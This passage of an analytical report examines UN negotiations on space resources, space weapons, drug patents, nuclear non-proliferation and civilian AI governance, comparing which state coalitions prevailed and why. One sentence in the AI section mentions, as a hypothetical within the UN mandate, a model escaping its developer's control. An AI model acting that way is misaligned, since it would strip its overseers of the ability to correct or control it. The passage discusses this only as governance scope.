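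### The 1996 declaration

Developing countries raised the question of benefits again in the space committee in the late 1980s. Early drafts from a group led by Latin American countries would have given developing countries a stronger claim to technology and assistance. France and Germany answered with a draft that stressed each state's freedom to choose its partners and terms.

The Assembly adopted the resulting declaration without a vote in December 1996. Under it, states should pay particular attention to the needs of developing countries, but they are "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in space cooperation. This was close to what the American senators had written about Article I in 1967. The declaration encourages both commercial and governmental cooperation and creates no new fund.

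The declaration ended a long argument about whether Article I obliges rich countries to hand over technology, and it may have made voluntary cooperation easier by removing the threat of forced transfers. Many developing countries have since obtained satellites, training and data through agreements with space agencies and companies. But the provider decides whether to offer such an agreement, and a country that gets no offer cannot use the declaration to demand one.

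### The Artemis Accords and the return of lunar mining

Interest in lunar mining revived in the 2010s, partly because scientists had found signs of ice near the Moon's poles that could supply water and rocket fuel. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In April 2020 President Trump signed an order encouraging the use of space resources, and NASA then laid out plans for bilateral agreements, as Buono reported at the time.

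Eight governments signed the resulting Artemis Accords in October 2020, and about 60 had signed by early 2026. The accords are not legally binding. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself the kind of territorial claim that the Outer Space Treaty forbids. They also promise to share scientific data and to announce "safety zones" around their lunar operations so that others can avoid interfering.

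The United States used the Artemis Accords to gather support for its reading of the law outside the UN committee, where any member could have blocked it. China and Russia have not signed the Accords and are planning their own lunar base. Developing countries are divided. India, Brazil, Nigeria and Rwanda signed, some probably because they hoped to take part in American missions. Saudi Arabia signed in 2022 and then left the Moon Agreement, while Australia and Mexico belong to both.

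The UN committee took up the subject again in 2021, when its legal subcommittee created a working group on space resources. Under a work plan that runs to 2027, the group is supposed to propose a first set of principles, which the General Assembly could then adopt. The group's members disagree about whether these principles should lead to binding rules and how far those who extract resources should share the benefits.

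The risk that missions will interfere with each other may make agreement easier this time. The most useful sites near the lunar south pole, where ice lies close to nearly continuous sunlight, are few and small, and a landing can blast dust across a neighbor's equipment. The United States and China so have a practical reason to agree on giving notice and keeping a distance. Countries that cannot reach the Moon still have no similar way to make those two share what they find.

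## Rival security proposals that block each other: weapons in space

The Outer Space Treaty does not cover conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Almost every government has agreed since the 1980s that these gaps are dangerous, and the General Assembly passes a resolution about an arms race in space every year. No new treaty has followed, because states define the danger differently. Russia and China define it as weapons stationed in space, above all American ones, while the United States and its allies define it as hostile or reckless conduct toward satellites, such as blowing one up with a missile.

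Suppose one state plans to put interceptors in orbit and its rival has a truck-launched anti-satellite missile. The rival could propose a ban on weapons in orbit, which would end the interceptor program but not restrict the missile. The first state could propose a ban on missile tests, which would hamper the rival without affecting the interceptors. Each state can sincerely propose its rule to make space safer and still reject the other's, so both proposals fail where decisions need consensus.

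### Two sets of forums and a stalled conference

As with information security, the UN handles the military side of space separately. The space committee in Vienna deals only with peaceful uses, while states discuss weapons in the First Committee and the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva.

The division is hard to maintain because the same machine can belong on both sides. For example, a spacecraft with a robotic arm for removing debris could also use the arm to damage a rival's satellite (Raju 2026, *Space security governance*).

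The Conference on Disarmament had a committee on the arms race in space from 1985 to 1994, but the committee never began negotiating a treaty. The conference needs consensus even for its yearly program of work, so any member can block talks on any subject. In the late 1990s the United States wanted to negotiate a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs. China would agree only if the conference also negotiated on space, which the United States refused to do. China relaxed its demand in 2003, but Pakistan later blocked the talks on bomb material for its own reasons. The conference has not negotiated a treaty since 1996.

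### What each side would forbid

Russia and China brought a draft treaty to the conference in February 2008. According to the Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*, states would promise not to place weapons in space, not to use or threaten force against objects there, and not to help others do so.

Thirteen months before the draft was presented, China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. When the draft was presented, the United States was preparing to shoot down a failed satellite of its own, and it did so later that month. The Stimson Center pointed out that the draft would not have prohibited the American shot or similar tests by Russia and China.

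Russia and China submitted a revised draft in June 2014. The version on the Space Security Portal (2014) defined a weapon in outer space as an object or component "produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt" other things. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* noted that the draft still did not cover ground-based weapons.

Western states answered with voluntary norms of behavior. The main examples are a code of conduct that the European Union drafted and a later American pledge against destructive missile tests.

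| Conduct | Draft treaty (2014) | EU code (2014 draft) | Test pledge (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationing a conventional weapon in orbit | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not covered |
| Keeping anti-satellite missiles on the ground | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Destroying one's own satellite in a missile test | Allowed | Discouraged, with exceptions | Renounced |
| Attacking another state's satellite | Forbidden, except in self-defense | Discouraged, with exceptions that include self-defense | Not covered |
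| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Checking | Left to a possible later protocol | Notices and consultations | None |

None of the proposals compared here forbids a state to keep missiles that can reach satellites. The United States complained for years that the Russian and Chinese draft ignored these missiles, and The Moscow Times (2015) reported that the United States voted against a related Russian resolution for the same reason. But the missile that destroyed the American satellite in 2008 was a modified missile-defense interceptor. A ban on every missile that can reach a satellite would have threatened American missile defenses as well as Chinese and Russian weapons, so it is not surprising that Western states proposed to limit tests instead.

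The two sides also disagreed about verification. According to Raju, the United States objected that the draft treaty lacked a full definition of a weapon, missed many threats and had no robust way to check compliance. The last objection is strong, because someone who inspected the spacecraft with the robotic arm before it launched could not tell whether its owner meant to use the arm on debris or on a Russian satellite. Few governments would allow such an inspection of a military satellite anyway.

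A ban on destructive tests is easier to check, because an explosion in orbit leaves debris that several countries can track. But Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) explains that states would have to monitor missile launches around the world, and that only the United States has a global system for detecting them. Russia and China would rely on their own partial coverage or on American data. A state could also fire a missile that deliberately misses its target, and learn much of what it wanted to know without creating debris.

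### The European code fails in New York

The EU published its first draft code in 2008 and revised it several times. Signatories would avoid damaging satellites, limit debris, and tell each other about launches and risky maneuvers. From 2013 the EU held three rounds of consultations, in Kyiv, Bangkok and Luxembourg. Russia and China submitted their revised treaty two weeks after the last round, which gave governments that disliked the code an alternative to cite.

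In July 2015 the EU invited governments to New York to negotiate the final text of its proposed code of conduct for outer space activities. More than a hundred attended, but many disputed whether the meeting had the authority to negotiate. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa jointly argued that a global code needed a mandate from the General Assembly. The EU had written the draft, run the consultations and chosen the timetable, so other governments had spent years commenting on a European document they had never agreed to work on. The meeting became another consultation, and the code went no further.

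The main dispute over substance concerned the wording on self-defense. The draft code asked states to refrain from destroying satellites unless safety, the reduction of debris or the UN Charter justified it, and explicitly mentioned the right of self-defense. The United States would hardly have accepted the code without that right. Several Latin American delegations feared that mentioning it would make attacks in space seem legitimate. Cuba raised a similar objection to wording on self-defense in the talks on network security two years later. Russia and China's own draft preserved the same right, so the wording alone cannot explain why they opposed the code.

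A General Assembly mandate would have removed the complaint about process, but it probably would not have produced an agreement, because Russia and China wanted a treaty and could have withheld consensus in a UN negotiation too. But the European procedure lost the support of countries such as Brazil and South Africa that had no anti-satellite weapons to protect.

### Guidelines that passed as good practice

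Meanwhile, the space committee was addressing some of the same conduct under the name "long-term sustainability" of space activities. It set up a working group on the subject in 2010, led by Peter Martinez of South Africa. In June 2019 the committee, which then had 92 members, adopted 21 voluntary guidelines by consensus. Under the guidelines, states should register their satellites, exchange contact details and data on orbits, check for possible collisions, and help developing countries build expertise.

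Russia, China and the United States could all accept these guidelines as sound engineering, because accidental satellite collisions harm every operator and nobody had to say whose weapons were the problem. Delegates had tried to agree on further guidelines, some closer to security, but left out those they could not agree on. In the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Martinez recalled that diplomats had deliberately aligned the guidelines with a 2013 report on confidence-building by experts under the First Committee. So the two tracks could reinforce each other when the measure was modest enough.

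An earlier technical text went further. In 2007, months after China's test, the space committee agreed by consensus on guidelines for limiting debris, one of which advised states not to destroy spacecraft deliberately where this would leave long-lived debris. China and Russia thus accepted, as advice on debris, something close to what they later opposed as arms control. Presenting the rule as good practice got it adopted, but Russia did not follow it. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter.

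### From responsible behavior to a test pledge

After the code failed, Britain took its central idea to the General Assembly. This move answered the complaint about process. Britain's 2020 resolution asked governments which actions in space they considered responsible and which they considered threatening. The Assembly adopted it in December by 164 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. A month earlier, the First Committee had approved it on the same day as four other resolutions on space security. NTI's *PAROS Treaty* lists among them a Russian text in which states promise not to be the first to place weapons in space.

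In December 2021, Britain then won approval for a working group open to every member state, by 150 votes to 8 with 7 abstentions. The group first met in May 2022. Global Issues' *Unity among nations, in push for greater space security at UN-led talks* (2022) reported wide participation, including by all five permanent members of the Security Council.

The United States had announced the month before that it would no longer conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and it asked other states to promise the same. In December 2022 the Assembly backed this request by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2019, abstained. Nearly forty states have since made the pledge, but Russia, China and India have not. The United States gave up little by making it, since it had already shown that it could hit a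 satellite and had no need to do it again. The pledge also did not limit American plans for weapons in orbit, which Russia and China most wanted to restrict.

The working group did find common ground on less ambitious matters. At its third session, in early 2023, most states wanted better access to data on what is in orbit and where, according to Breaking Defense's *At UN meeting, space cooperation picks up momentum* (2023). At the same session, China, Russia and Iran complained about American military activity and about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, which Ukraine was using in its war with Russia. The group finished its work that September without a report, because Russia would not accept even a procedural one recording that the meetings took place.

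### A veto over nuclear weapons in orbit

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it. The United States and Japan then drafted a Security Council resolution reaffirming the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The draft also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons to put in orbit, which the treaty does not forbid.

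Before the vote on 24 April, Russia and China proposed an amendment extending the call to weapons of every kind. The amendment needed nine votes and failed when the Council split 7 to 7, with one abstention. The main text then received 13 votes, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. In May, Russia put forward its own resolution against all weapons in space, which also failed, with 7 votes in favor and 7 against.

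A text that mostly repeated the existing ban failed even though all the governments involved said they supported that ban. Russia argued that singling out nuclear weapons would distract from other weapons, while American officials thought Russia was protecting its own program. Either may be right, but Russia's argument is a weak reason for a veto, because Russia could have voted for the narrow text and kept asking for the broad one. Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone voted for both the amendment and the main text.

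### What non-aligned states wanted

Most non-aligned states likewise supported both approaches. When the Assembly first adopted Russia's resolution against being the first to place weapons in space, in 2014, 126 states voted in favor, 4 voted against, and 46 abstained. The American test resolution received 155 votes, so at least 88 of the 193 members must have supported both resolutions. At least 82 of the Non-Aligned Movement's roughly 120 members must have voted for the American text, although the Movement's common position favors a binding treaty.

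A smaller group of members, including Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, voted with Russia and China against the test resolution. India and Pakistan abstained, each wary of giving up an option the other might keep. Brazil and Egypt acted as brokers.

Non-aligned states mostly treated norms as a step toward a treaty rather than a replacement for one. They also asked that new rules not hold back countries starting their own space programs. Many had practical concerns that neither side's proposal put first. At the July 2026 talks, the Philippines called for protecting satellite services that civilians and relief workers depend on, according to its space agency (PhilSA, 2026). A country that tracks typhoons by satellite can lose its warnings in a war between other states, whether the satellites are attacked from the ground or from orbit.

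These states can win any vote in the Assembly, but they cannot make the three main military powers in space accept the result.

### The merged working group

In 2023 the Assembly approved two rival working groups, as it had on information security. Britain proposed one on behavior in space, and Russia proposed one on a treaty. Brazil and Egypt led an effort to merge them, and the Assembly agreed in late 2024. The merged group may discuss both approaches. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two five-day sessions a year from 2025 to 2028.

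States spent most of the first session, in April 2025, on procedure. They could not agree on an agenda or on whether outside organizations could attend, so they held part of the session behind closed doors. *Open in Name Only* (West 2025) describes a group that was meant to move past the dispute between legal and voluntary measures but faltered at the start. Raju cites reports that Russia kept raising procedural objections while many other states wanted to begin. In July delegates adopted an agenda and agreed to admit outside organizations that no state objected to.

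By July 2026 delegations to the UN talks were at least discussing specific measures, including more information-sharing and special protection for civilian satellites. The Secure World Foundation suggested that states could mark such satellites in the UN's existing register, which would require no new treaty and no definition of a weapon. *Unlocking Progress on PAROS* (2025), from the Vienna research center VCDNP, recommends this sort of approach, taking one threat at a time, which participants had tried at a workshop. However, diplomats in a workshop do not have to defend their governments' weapons programs. The second year of talks ended with little progress, according to Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). The group has now used half its meeting time.

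Positions outside the group have hardened. In late 2025 only the United States and Israel voted against the General Assembly's yearly resolution on the arms race in space. The United States said it voted no because the resolution mentioned the Russian and Chinese draft. Earlier that year President Trump had ordered a missile defense system with interceptors in orbit, which the draft would forbid. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the First Committee that voluntary rules had proved unable to keep weapons out of space, according to Xinhua's *中国大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026). Li called the draft the only legal text on offer and invited others to improve it.

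An obvious compromise would be to ban both weapons in orbit and destructive missile tests. The United States would have to give up its interceptors, while Russia and China would have to give up tests they have so far refused to renounce. Each would also have to trust that the others' satellites were not weapons. Recent events make such trust less likely. On 5 December 2026 an American admiral said China had used a weapon from space for the first time and tried to hide it, and the US Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States was testing weapons there too, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). If the admiral is right, China has tested the kind of weapon its own draft treaty would keep out of space.

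## Which coalitions prevailed, and what explains it

Only four states have destroyed a satellite with a missile, yet talks on such weapons since 1985 have not produced a treaty. More than 130 governments took part in the biosafety talks and wrote a binding treaty in about four years. The number of governments involved therefore can't alone explain who gets what they want.

In the table below, a coalition wins a measure when the result mainly follows its framing. "Neither" means that governments agreed on no rules, that the new body can only host discussions, or that nobody has to pay. The Internet Governance Forum's small staff budget does not count as a win on money because it funds meetings, not access or network security.

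| Episode | Security-first coalition | Development-first coalition | Mandate | Text | Powers | Money | Institutional form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information security, from 1998 | Russia; United States as rival | None leading | Security | Security | Neither | Neither | Permanent discussion forum |
| Cybercrime convention, 2024 | Russia and allies | None leading | Security | Security | Not yet in force | Neither | Treaty awaiting ratification |
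| Information society summit, 2003–05 | Russia; United States | G77, with Brazil and Senegal prominent | Development | Development | Neither | Neither | Declarations |
| Internet Governance Forum, from 2005 | United States ("stability") | Brazil and other G77 critics | Both | Both | Neither | Neither | Discussion forum |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Most developing countries; EU | Miami Group, mainly on trade grounds | Security | Security | Security | Neither | Treaty with compliance committee |
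| Biological weapons talks, from 1994 | EU and others seeking stronger compliance | States invoking Article X | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither | Temporary working groups |
| Influenza framework, 2011 | Rich states that needed samples | Indonesia and supporters | Both | Both | Both | Development | WHO framework with company contracts |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Mostly rich states | Developing countries | Both | Both | Unsettled | Unsettled | Treaty not open for signature |
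| Synthetic biology, from 2018 | States seeking precaution | States seeking technology and training | Both | Both | Neither | Neither | Recommendations and expert groups |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | United States and Soviet Union | Brazil, United Arab Republic | Both | Security | Neither | Neither | Treaty without a body |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | None leading | Developing countries | Development | Development | Neither | Neither | Treaty with few parties |
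| Satellite television, 1982 | None leading | Developing countries | Development | Development | Neither | Neither | Voluntary principles |
| Orbital allotment plan, 1988 | None leading | Developing countries | Development | Development | Development | Neither | Binding ITU plan |
| Weapons in space, from 1985 | Russia and China; United States and allies | None leading | Security | Neither | Neither | Neither | Working group |

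The security and development framings each prevailed outright in four texts, another four texts combined them, and two negotiations produced no agreed rules. The columns further right in the table show fewer gains. Three bodies have real powers, and only the influenza framework requires anyone to pay.

These coalitions therefore won mostly wording and places on an agenda. The political scientist John Odell points out in *Negotiating Trade* that the value of getting an item onto an agenda depends on later events. Russia's 1998 agenda item led to a permanent body 27 years later, but no budget ever followed from the summit's development mandate.

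### Two codings that could go the other way

The table lists the Cartagena Protocol as a security-first victory because developing countries asked for protection from a possible danger. But they also wanted training, compensation for damage and protection for farmers' livelihoods, which a reader could reasonably call a development agenda. On that reading, no security-first coalition in the table won a body with powers without sharing the win, and development looks like the stronger framing. Under either label, the importers' main advantage was that they could close their markets to the exporters' crops.

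The influenza framework's funding is the other doubtful case. Companies' annual payments are development spending because Indonesia's campaign for benefits led to them and most of the money goes to laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries. They are also security spending, because a laboratory that detects a new virus early protects everyone. If they count as security spending, no development-first coalition won assured funding in any of the fourteen episodes.

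### Testing five explanations

The number of states that can cause a harm only partly explains these outcomes. A rule should be easier to negotiate when that number is small, because there are fewer governments to persuade and watch. This fits the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which only two states could have broken in 1963, and the difficulty of the biological weapons talks, since many countries have the necessary skills. But the talks on anti-satellite weapons have failed even though they involve few states, and governments agreed on a cybercrime convention even though almost any country can harbor online criminals. When few states are involved, each refusal also does more damage. The explanation doesn't apply to the Moon Agreement or most of the summit, where governments were arguing over shares of a benefit.

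It matters more whether the states able to cause the harm wanted the rule for themselves. Neither superpower saw much military value in bombs in orbit, and almost every government already prosecuted fraud before it accepted a convention on cybercrime. In the talks on weapons in space, by contrast, each side favors the rule that would mainly restrain the other. The Cartagena Protocol and the orbital plan count against this explanation, because they were adopted despite objections from crop exporters and satellite operators.

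The coalitions that won more than promises controlled something that others needed. Importing countries controlled access to their markets, Indonesia had virus samples, and ITU members could spoil the orbit for each other by causing interference. Coalitions without comparable leverage, at the summit and in the talks on the Moon and synthetic biology, received only promises. This explanation does not account for the ban on bombs in orbit, which the superpowers adopted without anyone forcing them.

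Leverage is easy to misuse as an explanation in hindsight, because one can nearly always find something that the winners controlled. Developing countries, for example, could have withheld consent to the summit's text on the internet until donors promised money. If that had worked, their leverage would now seem obvious. A fair test should count only what the other side would soon miss and could not get elsewhere, and only if the coalition is united enough to withhold it.

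A state's own goals and what others can withhold from it both affect what it expects to happen if the talks fail. Odell (2010), in *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations*, concludes that these perceived alternatives to a deal are a better guide to outcomes than a state's power or size. This fits the American position in Tunis. Odell also hypothesizes that negotiators become more cooperative when their alternative gets worse, which is roughly what happened to the crop exporters between Cartagena and Montreal.

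Public alarm came before several successes. The ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the influenza framework followed the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But the plan for allotting satellite orbits succeeded without public alarm, and the Pandemic Agreement is still unfinished even though Covid-19 caused far more alarm than swine flu.

Alarm seems to help a proposal only if the governments that must agree to it already believe in the remedy. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The United States still opposed the biological weapons protocol it had rejected that summer. But the attacks helped developing countries that wanted cheaper medicines, because the American government had itself threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic against anthrax.

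The choice between voting and consensus mostly affects whether a forum produces a text at all. States adopted the principles on satellite television by majority vote, and broadcasters ignored them. The consensus rule has helped keep the Conference on Disarmament deadlocked, but governments also adopted the Cartagena Protocol by consensus, so the rule does not prevent binding commitments. The cybercrime convention involved both methods, since Russia won the mandate to negotiate it in a divided vote and the General Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

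Odell expects a coalition's threat to block consensus to be more credible if the coalition is large, includes powerful states and has members who want the same thing. The Miami Group had only six members, but they included the United States, and the group blocked agreement in Cartagena. The African governments that held out for a Digital Solidarity Fund were numerous, but if they had blocked consensus, they would have lost a declaration they wanted.

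Self-interest and leverage together explain nearly all the binding rules in the table. The exception is the Moon Agreement, which binds fewer than twenty states, none of which could mine the Moon when it was written. Self-interest and leverage explain mandates and texts much less well. The summit's development coalition won those easily, even though it had nothing to withhold. Agreeing to discuss a subject or recognize a need commits a government to little, so framing probably has its largest effect on mandates and texts.

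### The 2001 declaration on medicines

A dispute over drug patents is better evidence that framing can change an outcome. Under the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, a government may issue a compulsory license, which lets a local company make a patented drug without the patent holder's permission in return for adequate payment. In November 2001, trade ministers meeting in Doha declared that TRIPS "should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health". Odell and Susan Sell (2006) set out to explain in *Reframing the issue* how a coalition "lacking obvious power" won this declaration over the opposition of drug companies and their home governments.

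The drug companies and the United States presented patents as property that a fair trading system should protect. Developing countries and campaign groups presented them as an obstacle between AIDS patients and treatment. *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment* (Morin and Gold, 2010) summarizes their argument as the claim that compulsory licenses would lead to generic drugs, lower prices and saved lives. The companies and the United States had begun to retreat before Doha. In 2001, 39 companies dropped a lawsuit against the South African government over AIDS drugs, and the United States announced it was withdrawing a trade complaint against Brazil.

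Odell and Sell reason that if the dominant powers' preferences alone had decided the matter, ministers would have adopted no declaration, or one that offered sympathy and changed nothing. Another coalition of developing countries at the WTO in the same period broke up and gained little, according to Odell's review. It worked under the same decision rule and its framing was weaker, but its demands were also broader.

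Organization also mattered. The BMJ's *Global health disruptors* (2018) credits a core group of Brazil, India and South Africa that stayed together throughout, and AIDS campaigners who raised public awareness. The coalition had some leverage too, because rich countries wanted a new round of trade talks and some developing countries would not agree to one without progress on medicines. Morin and Gold found no sign that anyone traded medicines for a specific concession, but they accept that nobody can clearly prove that arguments prevailed over power.

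The coalition's request was also modest. Shadlen (2004) explains in *Patents and pills, power and procedure* that developing countries lacked the power to rewrite the patent agreement. They instead asked ministers to clarify rules that already allowed compulsory licenses.

The declaration deferred the problem of countries without drug factories, which could not use a license at home and faced restrictions on imports. In 2003 WTO members adopted a procedure for such imports. Morin and Gold interviewed 54 people involved and concluded that participants had privately considered the procedure unworkable but agreed to it because each wanted to end the argument without being blamed for blocking a deal. In six years governments used the procedure once, to send 260,000 packs of AIDS drugs from Canada to Rwanda.

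Odell and Sell measured the gains against the situation before the 2001 talks, so this does not refute them. In 2006 and 2007, Thailand and Brazil issued compulsory licenses for domestic use of an AIDS drug, which the 2001 declaration probably made easier. In October 2020, India and South Africa tried to repeat the success by asking the WTO to suspend patents on Covid-19 products, again presenting the matter as one of life and death. Twenty months later, members adopted a narrow decision on vaccines that came too late to add much to the supply. The 2020 request threatened drug companies' most valuable products, while the 2001 declaration had mainly confirmed an existing exception.

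### The nuclear bargain

The explanation from self-interest and leverage was developed without the case of civil nuclear power, so that case offers a further test of it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American delegate, proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no state could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto.

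The Baruch Plan's failure fits the explanation. The Soviet Union did not want that rule for itself, and the United States could offer it little that Soviet scientists, who tested a bomb in 1949, would not soon have anyway.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology through a new agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to help countries use nuclear technology and to check that they did not use its help for military purposes. The suppliers had the leverage because most countries that wanted a reactor needed foreign equipment and fuel. India objected that inspections would burden the countries that needed help but not those that had nuclear weapons.

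By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union needed something in return, a promise from other states not to build bombs. They obtained it in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which has three main parts to its bargain:

- Under Article III, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material.
- Under Article IV, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge.
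- Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined commitments on non-proliferation, peaceful nuclear cooperation and disarmament, but only the first came with inspectors. IAEA members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, while technical cooperation depends largely on voluntary contributions. Article VI, which covers disarmament, has no deadline. The treaty gave a security-first coalition both inspection powers and assured funding, a combination found in none of the fourteen episodes in the table.

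Leverage explains this result less well. States without nuclear weapons gave up something the superpowers badly wanted, so their leverage should have won them firm duties in return. It did not, partly because many of them also wanted their neighbors inspected and would have lost that by refusing, and partly because they had most of their leverage before they signed. They regained some in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended, but agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for further promises on disarmament.

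Nuclear inspections had practical advantages that are rare for other technologies. Inspectors could weigh uranium and plutonium, and suppliers could refuse fuel to countries that would not admit inspectors. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons program until 1991, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

### How far these cases can be trusted

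The fourteen episodes are not independent tests. The Internet Governance Forum came out of the information society summit, and negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement had the influenza framework as a model. The Biological Weapons Convention's promise of exchange was copied from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the same two superpowers led the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, so the nuclear case is not fully independent either. Counting only separate bargains might leave about eight, too few to choose confidently among five explanations.

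These forums are also well known because something happened in them. Proposals that never reach an agenda leave few records, so the table probably overstates how often a coalition wins even a mandate.

Frames are hard to separate from interests because governments choose the frames that suit them. The United States spoke of stability when it controlled the address system. Isolating the effect of a frame would require a case where a government changed its position after hearing a new argument while its interests stayed the same. The Doha declaration comes closest, but by then the drug companies' reputation had become one of their interests. Outsiders can seldom watch such negotiations, as Odell notes, so they rely on archives and on what participants choose to tell them.

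This explanation would be wrong if a coalition with nothing to withhold had obtained a paid obligation from unwilling states. None of the fourteen did, but a search of less famous negotiations might find one that did.

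## How the same frames have competed in UN talks on AI

The UN's talks on AI are recent, and nothing in them yet obliges a government to do or pay anything. Their outcome is not settled, but states have made many of the same choices as in earlier technology talks. They have left military questions to other committees and funding to voluntary donors, and they have created a forum that may discuss AI but not make decisions.

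Governments worried about security led diplomacy on AI in 2023. In July Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, and in November it held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Most UN members did not take part in the summit. Four months later, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, with a title that ended in the words "for sustainable development".

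### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States drafted that resolution, 78/265, and submitted it under an agenda item on economic and social matters. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. Its preamble mentions accidents and malicious actors, but only in a long list of risks that also includes bias, discrimination and false information. In the operative part, governments encouraged each other to test AI systems for risks before deployment, and called on each other not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. They also agreed to help developing countries get access to AI.

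China drafted the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. Its title and text focus on capacity-building. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which many observers read as a criticism of American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The United States and China co-sponsored each other's resolutions. More than 120 states sponsored the American resolution and more than 140 sponsored the Chinese one. States could easily sponsor both, because neither was binding and neither ruled out the measures in the other.

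A text only about testing would probably have attracted far fewer sponsors, since only a handful of countries had advanced models to test. By putting safety into a development text, the United States got the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" into agreed language, and later UN texts repeat it. But the phrase entered UN usage as a condition for development, so a delegate who wants to discuss disasters has to start from a sentence about the Sustainable Development Goals.

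### Why the talks cover only civilian AI

Both resolutions apply only to AI outside the military domain, and governments kept that limit in later texts. They discuss military uses in the First Committee, which has passed its own resolutions on them, and in separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The limit probably made consensus possible, because neither the United States nor China wanted 193 governments discussing its defense programs.

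The limit excludes less than it may seem to. The mandate would cover a company's model helping a criminal group design a pathogen or escaping its developer's control, because both are civilian matters. It does not cover decisions to let AI choose targets or manage nuclear forces.

Civilian and military AI are difficult to separate because the same system can serve both purposes. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments in July 2026 that their talks concerned civilian AI but that "AI does not respect that line", since the same models and chips had moved onto battlefields. He then called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, although the forum had no mandate to discuss one.

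### What governments kept of the advisory body's plan

In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of experts, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a year later. The experts noted that governments, companies and organizations had adopted hundreds of guides and principles, but that none was truly global and whole parts of the world had no voice in the discussions. They proposed several new institutions, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund.

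Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025) reports that the Assembly set the terms of both bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325, and launched the dialogue that September. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus.

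A comparison of the experts' proposals with the adopted texts shows what each side lost.

| Subject | Advisory body's proposal (2024) | What governments adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular science report | Yearly, on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Yearly, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Warnings of new risks | Special reports when new risks emerge | No separate task, though the panel may write thematic briefs |
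| Discussion among governments | Twice-yearly policy dialogue | Two meetings, in 2026 and 2027 |
| Money | A global fund for AI | A request for "innovative voluntary financing options" |

The panel lost an explicit duty to warn of new dangers, though it can still do so. Developing countries lost the fund, at least for now. Governments also called the panel's reports non-prescriptive, which made it hard for the panel to recommend limits on anything.

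The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the gap in capacity between countries. The passages quoted on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page mention computing power, related skills, open-source software and open models, which makes them more specific about access than most safety language in UN texts.

### The vote on the panel's members

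The consensus did not last. By September 2025, the Trump administration was eight months into its term and opposed the whole project. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the United States strongly opposed the Dialogue in the Security Council the day before its launch.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117–2 to approve the forty experts, two of them American, whom Guterres had nominated to the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favor. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

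The United States, which had written the first UN text on safe AI, was now the main opponent of the body that would assess AI's risks. It was still concerned about dangerous capabilities, and in June 2026 it set up a voluntary system under which companies give federal agencies early access to their most advanced models. It wanted to handle the danger at home and with countries of its choosing.

### What the written submissions asked for

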